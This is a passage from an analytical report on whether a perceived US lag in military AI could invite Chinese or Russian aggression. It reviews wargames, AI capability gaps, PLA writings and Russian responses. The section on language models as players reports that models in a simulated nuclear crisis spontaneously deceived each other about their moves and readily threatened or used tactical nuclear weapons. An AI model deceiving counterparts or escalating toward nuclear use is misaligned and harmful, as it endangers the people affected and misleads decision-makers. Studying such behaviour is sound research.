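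Once the fighting began, players also chose which part of Purple's military network to attack: its sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making or weapons. Those who knew about Purple's AI discussed confusing its decision-support systems in the hope of slowing the war. They were wary of hitting data centres, which often stand beside civilian power and telecommunications equipment. Those who did not know about it preferred to destroy weapons, because they could be surer of the benefit. Some also worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms with outdated information and make their advice worse.

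The groups differed clearly only in the third round. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out. Players who did not know struck harder, though without nuclear weapons, arguing that heavier conventional strikes would make up for their poor intelligence and keep the war from growing. Yet the two groups gave similar estimates of the nuclear danger.

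That is the only significant difference among at least six that CSIS tested. Even if knowing about a rival's AI had no effect, six independent tests would produce at least one "significant" result about 26 percent of the time, so the experiment should be repeated before governments rely on it. If the result holds, a state that hides its AI to preserve surprise could face heavier attacks once a war begins.

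The experiment can't show whether an American lag would invite aggression. The players defended an ally and did not play a government tempted to attack. CSIS compared known AI with unknown AI, not a rival that is ahead with one that is behind, and in one passage it describes the known AI as balanced between the two sides. Because Purple always escalated, the players' choices can't show whether AI makes a war more likely to start.

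The sample was also too small for the lack of other differences to be very reassuring. If ignorance of Purple's AI had doubled the share of players choosing some forceful option, from 30 to 60 percent, an experiment with 14 or 15 players in each group would still have missed the effect more often than not. CSIS concludes that AI poses no risks on its own, but 29 players are too few to establish that. CSIS acknowledges that age, gender and type of experience might have affected the results, and it asks for larger trials with several levels of AI and more players from outside the United States.

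### AI weapons in a crisis near Taiwan

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger game that used the real countries, run by researchers at Stanford University and its Hoover Institution. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts advised an American president in a fictional crisis set in 2026. An American aircraft carrier and its escorts faced many small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

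In the first of two moves, each team recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The organisers randomly told the teams that the weapon's accuracy was high or low, and that its crew had trained with it a lot or a little. By the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired, causing casualties among the Chinese militia. The teams then had to respond to China, whose aim, also chosen at random, was either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

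Neither the weapon's accuracy nor the crew's training had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended, but China's behaviour did. This is some evidence against the idea that governments become bolder as soon as their AI improves. The evidence is limited, because the experiment tested one weapon on one group of ships rather than a general lead in military AI. The sample was also smaller than the number of participants suggests, because each team made its decisions together. If the organisers spread the briefings evenly, they compared about 24 teams with 24 others. That comparison would detect a rise from 30 to 60 percent in the share of teams making a given recommendation only a little more than half the time.

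Hoover has also asked players to take China's side. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a session in Washington in autumn 2025 in which political staffers and China specialists played the vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. In the scenario, the United States had announced new anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles for Taiwan, China had responded with huge exercises, and an American carrier had arrived. A Chinese naval commander asked to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the area and open fire by itself. The system had been right 95 percent of the time in tests but had never been used in combat.

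Every group allowed the system to run only if a person gave the final order to fire, and none changed its mind as the crisis grew worse. The system malfunctioned anyway and killed Americans, which brought the two countries close to war. The players' choices showed caution about handing decisions to AI, but the game did not test whether having AI would lead them to start a war. The choices of people in Washington may also be a poor guide to what Chinese generals would do.

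The Hoover players' caution matters for one theory of how AI might deter an attack. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, imagined in 2019 that President Kennedy could have programmed weapons to fire on any Soviet ship that crossed the American blockade line around Cuba. If Moscow had believed that no human would decide whether to fire, it might have turned its ships back. But Kennedy would have had to trust a machine to judge every ambiguous incident correctly. If real leaders are as cautious as the players, they will rarely make such threats, and rivals will have reason to doubt the ones they do make.

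An American lead in military AI could also make a crisis near Taiwan more dangerous. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment warns that if the United States used AI so well that it might quickly win a conflict over the island, China would be under pressure to use nuclear weapons right away. American AI might then deter China from starting a war, but make any war that did start more likely to become nuclear. Testing this would require a wargame in which the Chinese side was losing fast.

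### Players who think they are falling behind

RAND has run games about a perceived US lag, but in them Americans decide how to respond. According to Girven, RAND held 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios about AGI, and players spent more than 1,400 hours in them combined. Each session lasted two hours, so the average session had about 13 players.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots. American intelligence agencies first tell the players that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for help. The players discuss what the president should do.

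Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. They were more open to options that might speed up American AI but make the relationship with China less stable. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. This fits the warnings of Burdette and Demelash and of Frelinger and Mueller about belief in a permanent lead. But the players already held these beliefs before the game, and hawkish people may be more inclined to believe in first-mover advantages. If so, changing the belief might not change their advice.

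The players also had trouble judging whether China could reach AGI in a year and whether the American company had already reached it. A real president might have to make the same judgements from worse information, since a company seeking government support has a motive to exaggerate.

Of these games, Intelligence Rising, a strategy game that Gruetzemacher and Avin (2025) helped to study, comes closest to showing a preventive attack. Some teams represent governments, such as those of the United States and China, and others represent technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that government teams that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI system. The game's developers said they had grown more worried about this over time.

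TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the 12 players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. This was the moderator's judgement rather than a Chinese team's decision to invade, so it is evidence of what the moderator found plausible. The game's developers also observed that disruptions to chip supplies tended to slow AI without stopping it and to make the world less stable. If that is right, an American export ban could give Beijing a motive to act without ending the AI development that Washington fears.

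The organisers designed these games to help people think through unfamiliar problems and did not randomly vary which side was ahead. "Sometimes" could mean one session in three or one in thirty. Players may attack because it makes the game more interesting, or because they expect a game about an AI race to include an attack.

### Language models as players

Running hundreds of simulated crises with language models can cost the same as one session with human experts. Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Without being told to, they tried to deceive each other about their next moves and reasoned about what their opponents believed. Keating adds that the models were extremely likely to make nuclear threats and use tactical nuclear weapons, but that other researchers have made models' choices less aggressive by changing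 the instructions.

Such results are weak evidence about human leaders, because language models can act differently from people in the same game. When the Stanford and Hoover researchers gave their Taiwan game to three older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. The more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o did so for only ten and nine actions, respectively. The models behaved much the same whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, and their simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the researchers gave it the president's priorities, even though these included avoiding escalation.

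Newer models may imitate people better, but researchers would have to test that. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows why such players escalate. Writing in War on the Rocks, they say wargames should include AI because armed forces will use it in their own decisions, but only after researchers have calibrated the AI players and the games.

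Leaders who consult models that tend to recommend force could become more willing to fight, regardless of which country has the better military AI. According to Keating, the general commanding American forces in South Korea has told reporters that he regularly consults ChatGPT for help with command decisions.

### An experiment that would test the claim

A direct test would have players act as China's leaders. They would all read the same briefing about Taiwan, except for two facts that the organisers would vary at random: whether China's military AI is ahead of America's or behind it, and whether the balance will stay the same for ten years or move in America's favour. A baseline group would read that the two countries are level and will remain so. The players would then choose whether to wait, demand concessions, impose a blockade or invade. Opportunism and fear of decline predict different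 changes from the baseline group's choices.

| China's military AI today | Expected trend | If opportunism drives aggression | If fear of decline drives aggression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | No change | More force | No change |
| Ahead | America catches up and passes China | More force | More force |
| Behind | No change | Less force | No change |
| Behind | America's lead grows | Less force | More force, if victory still looks possible |

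Players should also estimate the chance that an invasion would succeed. If the AI gap did not change their estimates, it could hardly make them bolder in the way American officials fear. Another group could read that China has gained an equal advantage from extra ships and missiles instead of AI. If that group behaved like the players with better AI, AI would affect decisions only by changing how likely victory seemed, and older research on military balances would apply directly to AI.

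To test Fearon's argument, the organisers would need a version in which two sides can bargain. They could tell the Chinese players that China is ahead, and tell the American players either the same thing or that the two countries are level. His theory predicts more wars when the two sides are told different things, and more American concessions when both are told that China is ahead.

Such an experiment would need many more people than the existing ones. Each group would need about 42 players to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 60 percent in the share of players who use force. Detecting a rise from 30 to 45 percent would take about 160 players per group, or 800 for the five groups. If players decided in teams, the organisers would need that many teams. A survey experiment, in which people read a short version of the briefing and answer alone, could reach these numbers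 far more cheaply, but it would not reproduce the arguments and time pressure of a real crisis.

Finding suitable players would be even harder. Americans playing Chinese leaders would mostly show what Americans expect of Beijing, and serving Chinese officers would probably refuse to take part or give the official answer. The organisers could run the same game with retired officials from several Asian countries and the United States. If only the Americans had China attack when it was ahead in AI, the result would be better evidence of American fears than of Chinese intentions. The organisers would also have to hide the AI gap among many other facts, because players who realised the game was about AI might give it more weight than a real leader would.

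## The military AI gap in 2026 and how Beijing and Moscow see it

No one can tell Chinese leaders for certain whether China is ahead or behind in military AI, the way the organisers of a wargame can tell its players. In 2026 American companies have the best AI models and the most computing power, Chinese yards build far more ships than American yards, and outsiders can't tell which country's armed forces make better use of AI.

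In July 2026 the Washington think tank Brookings asked three experts about military strength more broadly. Its *Who holds the advantage?* (2026) includes the view that China is not even close to parity and that American forces are ahead under the sea. According to *Who Holds the Advantage?*, a summary from the Mexican university UDLAP, the answer depends on the kind of war and where it takes place. The United States leads in global logistics, overseas bases and naval operations far from home, but a war over Taiwan would be fought near the Chinese coast. In *Understanding China's military*, Czin and Culver discuss the PLA's strengths, and Culver, a former CIA analyst, puts geography first.

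The gap in AI also depends on which part of it one measures.

| Layer | Ahead in late 2026 | Why the leader may still worry |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | United States | Chinese developers follow within months |
| Advanced chips and computing power | United States | Some chips reach China despite export bans |
| Use of AI inside the armed forces | Unclear | Neither side can measure the other |
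| Drone swarms | Possibly China | Chinese swarms have never fought a war |
| Submarines and submarine hunting | United States | China is working to catch up |
| Ships and arms production | China | Corruption has led to defective weapons |

### Models and chips

The gap between the best American and Chinese AI models on Arena, a public leaderboard, shrank from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent, according to Stanford University's *AI Index*, cited in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026). Arena shows people answers from two unnamed models, asks which is better, and turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If the leading model has about 1,500 points, a 2.7 percent gap is about 40 points, and people should prefer the leading model's answer about 56 percent of the time. With a 17 percent gap, they should prefer it about 81 percent of the time.

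These votes show which answers people like, not whether a model can work alone for days or help plan an air campaign. Chhabra and Pimpale measured the American lead in time and put it at between six and nine months.

Like Chhabra, Elbaum blames much of the gap's narrowing on distillation, or training on a better model's answers. He cites a 2023 Stanford project that produced a capable imitation for $600. That figure makes copying look easier than it is, because the project started from a model that Meta had already trained. A Chinese company trying to match the newest American models still needs a strong starting model of its own and many chips.

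As a remedy, he wants the Pentagon to place liaison staff inside AI companies and, when they spot a breakthrough, to arrange exclusive use of the new model before its public release. This would make the gap harder for Beijing to see, because Chinese analysts who judged American strength by the public models would be looking at older technology. American analysts have the same problem judging China. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China runs models it does not release, so the true gap "may be smaller or larger" than public comparisons suggest.

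The American advantage in chips is larger, and Chinese institutions appear to recognise it. Sizov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that at least seven university laboratories that support the PLA have tried to obtain advanced chips from the American company Nvidia. Two of the universities, Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", an elite group that works for the armed forces. These attempts suggest that Chinese substitutes were too weak or too scarce, though they don't prove that the laboratories got the chips.

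Some chips still reach China. *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Nvidia was caught up in a scandal in December 2026 over the diversion of its chips there. That month Horacio Rozanski, head of the defence contractor Booz Allen, told the Reagan National Defense Forum that anyone building AI into a network for aiming weapons would want such chips. His company sells AI to the American government, but his claim is technically plausible.

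Shortage has also changed what Chinese companies try to do. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) argues that industry constraints and Beijing's policy have led Chinese developers to compete in different areas from American developers. A Chinese official could therefore concede that the best model is American without thinking that China is losing. Comparing only the best models could also lead American officials to miss a Chinese lead in another area.

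### Using AI inside the armed forces

In November 2026 two committees of the House of Representatives reported that the PLA uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen in cyber training, including exercises in "intelligent attack". Purchasing records showed that the PLA wanted servers able to run such models for a command system. People linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had also visited the Beijing headquarters of the AI developer Zhipu several times, most recently in August, though nobody has disclosed what they discussed. Other uses were routine, such as writing medical records. These details come from ChinaTechNews's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026).

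The committees' Republican chairmen want Washington to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, so they had a reason to stress the military connection. Purchasing records are still better evidence than speeches, because a unit that asks for a server probably means to use it, but they can't show whether the software works or commanders trust it. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concludes that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has built AI into its current forces.

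American forces have more experience of war and a longer history of linking sensors to weapons. At the December forum Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Armed Services and Intelligence Committees, compared China's new targeting network with the American Joint Fires Network, which he said the United States had been working on "for a long, long time". Such a network combines data from satellites, aircraft and ships so that a missile can hit a moving target far out at sea. AI sorts the data, picks likely targets and can suggest which weapon to use. Rounds said he had known that the Chinese were adding AI to their network, but that over the past year this had gone "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined".

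Rounds may have seen secret evidence, but he didn't say how well the Chinese network performs, and a November study gives reason for doubt. For *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) interviewed military operators from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt with the PLA first-hand. They conclude that the PLA could struggle with "dynamic targeting", which means quickly finding, hitting and assessing targets that nobody planned for. AI ought to help with this, so the weakness may not last if the senator is right about the pace. But software alone won't fix a command system in which a military commander shares authority with a political commissar.

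Washington has also hindered its own efforts. In early 2026 it declared Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, a supply-chain risk, which effectively barred the company from government work.

Taiwan is further behind than either. Chao and Bresnick read nearly 50 articles about AI that Taiwan's military journals and its defence ministry's think tank had published since 2023. The writers complained that the ministry had no unified framework for AI and no common technical standards, so each service could end up buying systems that don't work with the others'. The ministry has set up an AI office and is encouraging the services to adopt AI tools. In the first days of a war, Taiwan's forces might do most of the fighting, so a Chinese planner would have to compare the PLA with them as well as with the Americans.

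### Drones, submarines and factories

China's strongest claim to a lead is in drone swarms. In January 2026 a PLA institution tested a swarm in which a single soldier supervised about 200 drones, and Chinese state television showed the result. One Taiwan-based analyst said that China may have passed the United States in AI for swarms, according to Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026). This evidence is weak, because a televised test can easily be made to look better than it was and the analyst said only that China may be ahead. But the claim fits China's position as the world's main maker of small drones. If it is true, Beijing leads in one of the weapons that Admiral Paparo expects to matter most around Taiwan, although he thinks cheap drones mostly help the defender.

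The United States has the advantage underwater. Jones and colleagues call submarine and anti-submarine warfare an "Achilles' heel" for the Chinese navy. AI has not yet changed undersea warfare much for any navy. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) argues that physics still makes submarines hard to detect, which supports Winter-Levy against Pimpale. American submarines could probably still reach a Chinese invasion fleet even if the PLA had better AI on the surface.

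Manufacturing capacity may matter more than any of this in a long war. China's military and commercial shipbuilding capacity is roughly 230 times that of the United States, according to the essay *The Pentagon's Missing China Strategy*. The figure includes yards that build cargo ships, so it overstates China's advantage in building warships, but China would still be ahead after any plausible correction. A Washington consultancy found that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States does (CBS News, *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*, 2026).

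Missile supply is the tightest constraint on the United States. Some of the most important types take three to four years to produce, according to CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?*, so a missile ordered in December 2026 would arrive in late 2029 or 2030. A seven-month gap in AI models could open and close several times in that period.

AI can't make up for a shortage of missiles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American forces find 200 worthwhile targets a week and have 150 missiles to fire at them. If better AI found 400 targets, they would still have only 150 missiles. AI could help by picking the 150 targets that matter most, but the number of missiles limits its value. A government that saw itself ahead in AI but short of missiles would have good reason to worry about a long war.

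American analysts have drawn gloomy conclusions from the industrial figures. Jones (2026) writes in *Wartime Footing* that the United States has lost "overmatch" against China, meaning the ability to overwhelm it in every kind of fighting. A country can lose overmatch and still be stronger, and *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025) judges that the United States would probably win a large war today, though China has the industrial momentum.

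Beijing therefore hears several American accounts. *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, a podcast by Hass, Chan and Edelman, opens with a clip of President Trump saying "We are leading China by a lot." Rounds was alarmed by China's progress, and Jones thinks the US has lost its old superiority. All three could be right, since Trump was talking about AI in general, Rounds about the speed of one military programme and Jones about the whole balance of forces. A Chinese reader could find support in these accounts for either American weakness or an American lead.

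### What Chinese military writers say

The PLA describes its modernisation in three stages. Stokes (2024), in testimony to a congressional commission, explains them as mechanisation (fielding modern equipment), informatisation (connecting that equipment to networks) and "intelligentisation" (adding AI, quantum computing and big data). In 2020 China set a goal of speeding up all three together by 2027. According to CNAS in 2023, China argues that its system of government gives it an advantage here, partly because of its policy of joining civilian and military technology.

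Xi Jinping has repeatedly raised military AI, and in July 2026 he told a Politburo study session that the armed forces should make more use of autonomous technology and AI. Qi (2026), a scholar at Peking University, writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that China and the United States both see military AI as a key factor in the future balance of power.

Sophie Wushuang Yi, who teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Defense News that despite Chinese enthusiasm for AI, the country's open academic literature is "frank" that China cannot at present close the overall gap with the United States in military AI. She describes the official attitude to AI in the armed forces as cautious. Writers may admit a gap to seek funding, much as American officials do, and a government that wanted to hide its strength would have reason to let them publish. But Yi's account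 is also consistent with China's scramble for Nvidia chips, since pursuing them just to feign weakness would be expensive.

The Chinese reaction to AlphaGo shows how observers abroad can read too much into an American success. In 2016 this program, built to play the board game Go by the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind in London, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Chinese military thinkers took the victory as a sign that machines might one day rival commanders at strategy, and some Chinese advisers compared it to Sputnik. Unlike Sputnik, which a government had launched, AlphaGo was a company's project, but the comparison treated its success as a measure of American state power. The following year, Beijing published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

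American use of AI in the 2026 air campaign against Iran was a more direct military lesson. Malcolm Davis, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, sees no reason the PLA would not learn from it and build something similar. That August, the leading Chinese defence journal *China Military Science* carried an article by the major general who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University. According to Sizov, he argued that the PLA must gather enormous amounts of combat data, let algorithms produce the best plans, and automate some decisions in real time. His position gives him an obvious interest in larger budgets for algorithms, but the PLA does have little combat data of its own because it has not fought a major war since 1979.

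#### Commanders and machines

The largest study of what the PLA publishes about AI is Lim (2026), *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. Lim used combinations of Chinese keywords to search more than 145,000 articles from the PLA's official newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, from January 2018 to June 2026. About 57,000 dealt with AI, command or party control.

| Subject of the article | 2018 | 2025 |
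|---|---|---|
| AI, intelligentisation or uncrewed systems | 967 | 2,513 |
| A human commander keeps the final decision | 45 | 153 |
| AI and the quality of its data | 9 | 77 |

Lim stresses that the newspaper insisted on human command more and more often, but most of the increase came from its growing coverage of AI. The share of AI articles that made the point rose only from about 5 percent to about 6 percent, and this steadiness is more telling than the increase. The newspaper's writers argue that only a person can bear responsibility for a war, and they make this case in military terms over 20 times as often as in terms of party control. The Americans who played Chinese leaders in the Hoover Institution's game also insisted that a person give the order to fire.

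Xi has meanwhile removed many of the PLA's senior commanders. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. They were the last two men at the top of the PLA with much operational experience. Only one of the six officers Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022 remained, and he had spent his career in discipline inspection. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have permanent holders.

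Sam Bresnick and two colleagues studied thousands of PLA purchasing requests. They argue that China's leaders do not fully trust this chain of command and may hope that AI will make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim finds almost no support in the *PLA Daily* for using AI this way. The purchasing records and editorials may both reflect real views, since the people who buy the systems and the officers who write about them may want different things. But every article in the newspaper needs official approval, so Lim doesn't claim to know what individual officers believe.

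The purges could also corrupt the data that military AI systems learn from. New disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", so the leadership knows that units exaggerate. Suppose 12 of 20 brigades are ready for war, and the commanders of four others falsely report that theirs are too. A planning tool that uses these reports would count 16 ready brigades. If planners think a landing needs 15, they would wrongly conclude that they have enough. Systems that rely on cameras or sonar have less of this problem, as Lim points out, because nobody's career depends on what a sensor records.

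The *PLA Daily* discusses biased data at length, and it mentioned data fabrication 24 times in the first half of 2026, up from six times in all of 2025. Lim searched in several ways for an article connecting the fear created by the purges to bad data in military AI, and found none. Perhaps no officer has noticed the connection, but more likely nobody is allowed to print it, since that would mean blaming Xi's own campaign. Published sources can therefore reveal little about the weakness that would matter most in a decision to attack.

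### Fear of American technology in Beijing

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) reports in its Annual Threat Assessment that China aims to replace the United States as the world leader in AI by 2030. It also judges that Chinese officials probably fear that Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence, will make Washington more willing to start military action against China in a crisis. These officials thus seem to share the worry, raised in Pimpale's scenario, that missile defences could undermine nuclear retaliation.

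The Intelligence Community expects rivals to respond to new American satellites with new weapons and more aggressive strategies, and calls this a security dilemma. In late 2026, news emerged that China had tested what American officials believe is a space-based missile interceptor. Trevithick reports that Admiral Paparo said he was "surprised by the brazenness" of the test. Chinese leaders might have called it a response to Golden Dome.

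*Peace Disease* gives Chinese officers another reason for concern by recommending that the United States attack PLA networks aggressively in wartime to spread confusion and set commanders against commissars. Publishing the idea may help deterrence by making a PLA attack look less likely to succeed. But the threat, like Paparo's talk of blinding an enemy, also weakens crisis stability.

For now, fear seems to be making Beijing prepare rather than strike. The Intelligence Community thinks Chinese leaders will try to reduce tension with Washington when doing so protects their interests and buys time to strengthen their position. They presumably expect to use that time well, but they would be less confident of this if they came to believe that American AI was improving faster than China could respond.

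### Does AI affect the timing of a move on Taiwan?

In their latest published assessment, from March 2026, US intelligence agencies judge that Beijing has no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no set date for unification. Beijing would prefer to unify without force, though the PLA continues to prepare for an invasion. Chinese officials recognise that a landing would be extremely difficult and could easily fail, especially if the United States intervened.

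The Intelligence Community names three things that Beijing will almost certainly consider before using force: the PLA's readiness, Taiwan's politics and actions, and whether the United States would intervene. AI isn't on the list, but the list isn't complete, and AI could affect the factors that are on it. A better targeting network would make the PLA readier and might lead Beijing to believe that American ships would stay away. A US lag in AI would then be one of many influences on Beijing's decision.

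This judgement sounds milder than the Pentagon's. In late 2025 the Pentagon said that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027 and was refining options to take the island by "brute force", according to Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). It had also found that the PLA tested essential parts of those options in 2024, including strikes on American forces in the Pacific, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). The two assessments are compatible, since the PLA can aim to be ready by 2027 without having orders to attack that year. When William Burns, a former CIA director, spoke about 2027, many people took him to mean that China planned to attack then. The new assessment contradicts that reading, as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) notes.

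It is hard to say how much weight the March judgement deserves. The public version didn't explain its reasoning on Taiwan, and it appeared while Trump was taking a more conciliatory line towards China and preparing to meet Xi, according to The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026). Nobody has shown that politics changed the text. The National Interest (2026) published a complaint that the agencies had hedged on the most likely scenario in a Taiwan crisis. Beijing's response doesn't help settle the question, since its foreign ministry spokesman replied that "the Taiwan issue is China's internal affair", according to AFP's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027, US intel report* (2026).

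None of these officials or analysts ties the date of a Chinese move to the state of AI. The closest official link is the goal Stokes describes of faster progress in intelligentisation and the two other stages by 2027, but that is a modernisation target. Rounds's warning that AI in targeting networks means war "could happen a lot more quickly" is about the speed of a crisis. The analyst Joel Wuthnow, whose argument Lim summarises, suggests that the late 2020s will be a dangerous period because Xi will by then have commanders who are better qualified but less able to contradict him when he is too optimistic about a war.

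FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) argues that Chinese planning tools trained on censored intelligence could give Beijing an inflated sense of its own superiority. This is the most specific argument that AI could lead to a war over Taiwan, and it does not depend on an American lag. In the earlier example, Beijing attacks if it puts its chance of success above 0.6, so an estimate of 0.65 would lead it to attack even if the true chance were 0.5. The argument is inferred from how the Chinese bureaucracy works, since no outsider has examined such a tool. It is plausible because the rules against faked training results target the same habit that would cause the error.

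Culver doubts that Xi will order an invasion as soon as the PLA is capable of one, an assumption behind much of the American debate. He argues that Washington might provoke the war it wants to deter if it sent troops to Taiwan, gave it long-range strike missiles or promised outright to defend it. This agrees with Fravel's finding that China has mostly used force when its claims were weakening. If both are right, an AI lead would make China more capable of attacking but would not give it a reason to.

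### How Moscow sees the gap

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He also said that nobody should have a monopoly on it, and that Russia would share its knowledge if it became the leader. Americans have quoted the first remark ever since as proof of Russian ambition, but they mention the other two less often. Russia was already well behind in AI when Putin spoke, so the first remark sounds at least as much like worry as like a plan.

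The war in Ukraine has given Russia practical experience that neither China nor the United States can match. Russian and Ukrainian forces have both used software that lets a drone keep following a target after jamming cuts the link to its operator. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community, each side counters the other's new weapons within weeks. A Russian general might conclude that adapting this quickly matters more than a better AI model built in California. But this experience loses its value over time, and Ukraine has it too.

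Russian drones also show how much Moscow depends on other countries. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can choose its own targets, had a Chinese-made computer with an Nvidia processor. Small chips like this are easier to smuggle than those used to train frontier models, so sanctions have not stopped Russia from putting AI into weapons. But sanctions do make it very hard for Russia to compete at the frontier. Chinese exports of goods with both civilian and military uses help keep Russian arms production going, and if Russia fell out with Beijing, it could lose its best route to the hardware.

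Moscow has responded to its fear of American technology by developing new nuclear weapons. In March 2018 Putin presented new delivery systems, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo, as an answer to American missile defences. The US Intelligence Community still thinks Moscow regards American long-range precision weapons and future missile defences as threats to its nuclear deterrent. Russia is modernising its arsenal despite several failed tests, and is developing a satellite meant to carry a nuclear anti-satellite weapon.

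Putin was complaining about missile defence, and he might have wanted the new weapons anyway for prestige or to satisfy the arms industry. But the American systems he named are among those that AI could improve most, by finding mobile launchers and guiding interceptors. Fearon expected a government in this position to look for other ways to deliver its bombs, and Russia has done so. So far it has responded to its fear of falling behind by building stranger weapons and making nuclear threats, rather than by attacking the United States before the gap grows.

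An American lag in AI would do little to change Russia's weakness at the frontier, even if Moscow believed the lag was real. US weapons shortages would probably tempt Moscow more, because interceptor stocks are a better guide than AI models to whether Washington could respond in Europe. CSIS found that fighting or deterring wars in Europe and the Pacific at once would be even harder for the United States than a long war with China alone, because both theaters would need weapons that take years to replace.

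## How governments and companies have displayed AI capability since 2023

Beijing and Moscow can't inspect American military AI, so they judge it partly by what Washington and American companies show, on purpose or by accident. Americans judge China the same way. Outsiders can see each display and the public reply to it, but they can't tell whether it prevented an attack, because there would also be no war if nobody had meant to attack. Suppose the chance of a Chinese attack on Taiwan is 5 percent a year, and a display cuts it to 2 percent. The chance of three years of peace would be 86 percent without the display and 94 percent with it, so three peaceful years are hardly any evidence that the display worked.

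### Drones in a speech and drones in a parade

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She presented it as an answer to China's advantage in numbers. She wanted Chinese leaders to consider the risks of aggression every day and conclude that "today is not the day".

Replicator was a cheap signal, at about $500 million a year, or roughly 0.06 percent of the Pentagon's budget, apart from the embarrassment of missing a public deadline. When that deadline passed in August 2025, American forces had received hundreds of systems rather than thousands. The Pentagon kept many details secret, which left Chinese analysts unsure of the true number but also kept them from seeing whatever worked well.

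Beijing may have learned more from Replicator's shortfall than from its announcement, since any government can announce a drone programme. The shortfall suggested that the Pentagon buys new weapons slowly even when its second most senior official is pushing for them. It is hard to identify any Chinese decision that Replicator changed.

On 3 September 2025, China displayed very large uncrewed submarines, stealth drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, and four-legged robots at a Beijing parade marking the eightieth anniversary of the end of the Second World War. Vladimir Putin and North Korea's Kim Jong Un stood beside Xi Jinping. At most, the parade proved that China could build the hulls and airframes. Observers could not tell from seeing a submarine on a truck whether it could find a target without a crew, and a weaker state could have displayed empty shells. In 1955, American observers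 of a Moscow air display overestimated the Soviet bomber force, reportedly because the same aircraft circled back and flew past again.

The Chinese display was more believable than that one because Americans already knew that China makes more small drones than any other country. On social media, President Trump accused Xi, Putin and Kim of conspiring against the United States. He later told reporters that the Chinese had hoped he was watching, "and I was watching". Trump was probably the parade's intended audience, but it is unclear from his remarks what he concluded about Chinese AI. The parade also included new nuclear missiles, which may have mattered more to American planners than the robots.

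### DeepSeek and the new Sputnik

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as some of the best American ones in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone could download R1 and test it, which made its performance very hard to fake. Publishing the weights meant giving up a good deal of secrecy, but DeepSeek was a company looking for users and prestige, and R1 provided no evidence of what the PLA could do.

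DeepSeek's claim about cost shocked Americans most. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model R1 was built on, took 2.788 million hours of chip time, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure left out salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the chips, but many people took it for the total cost of developing the model.

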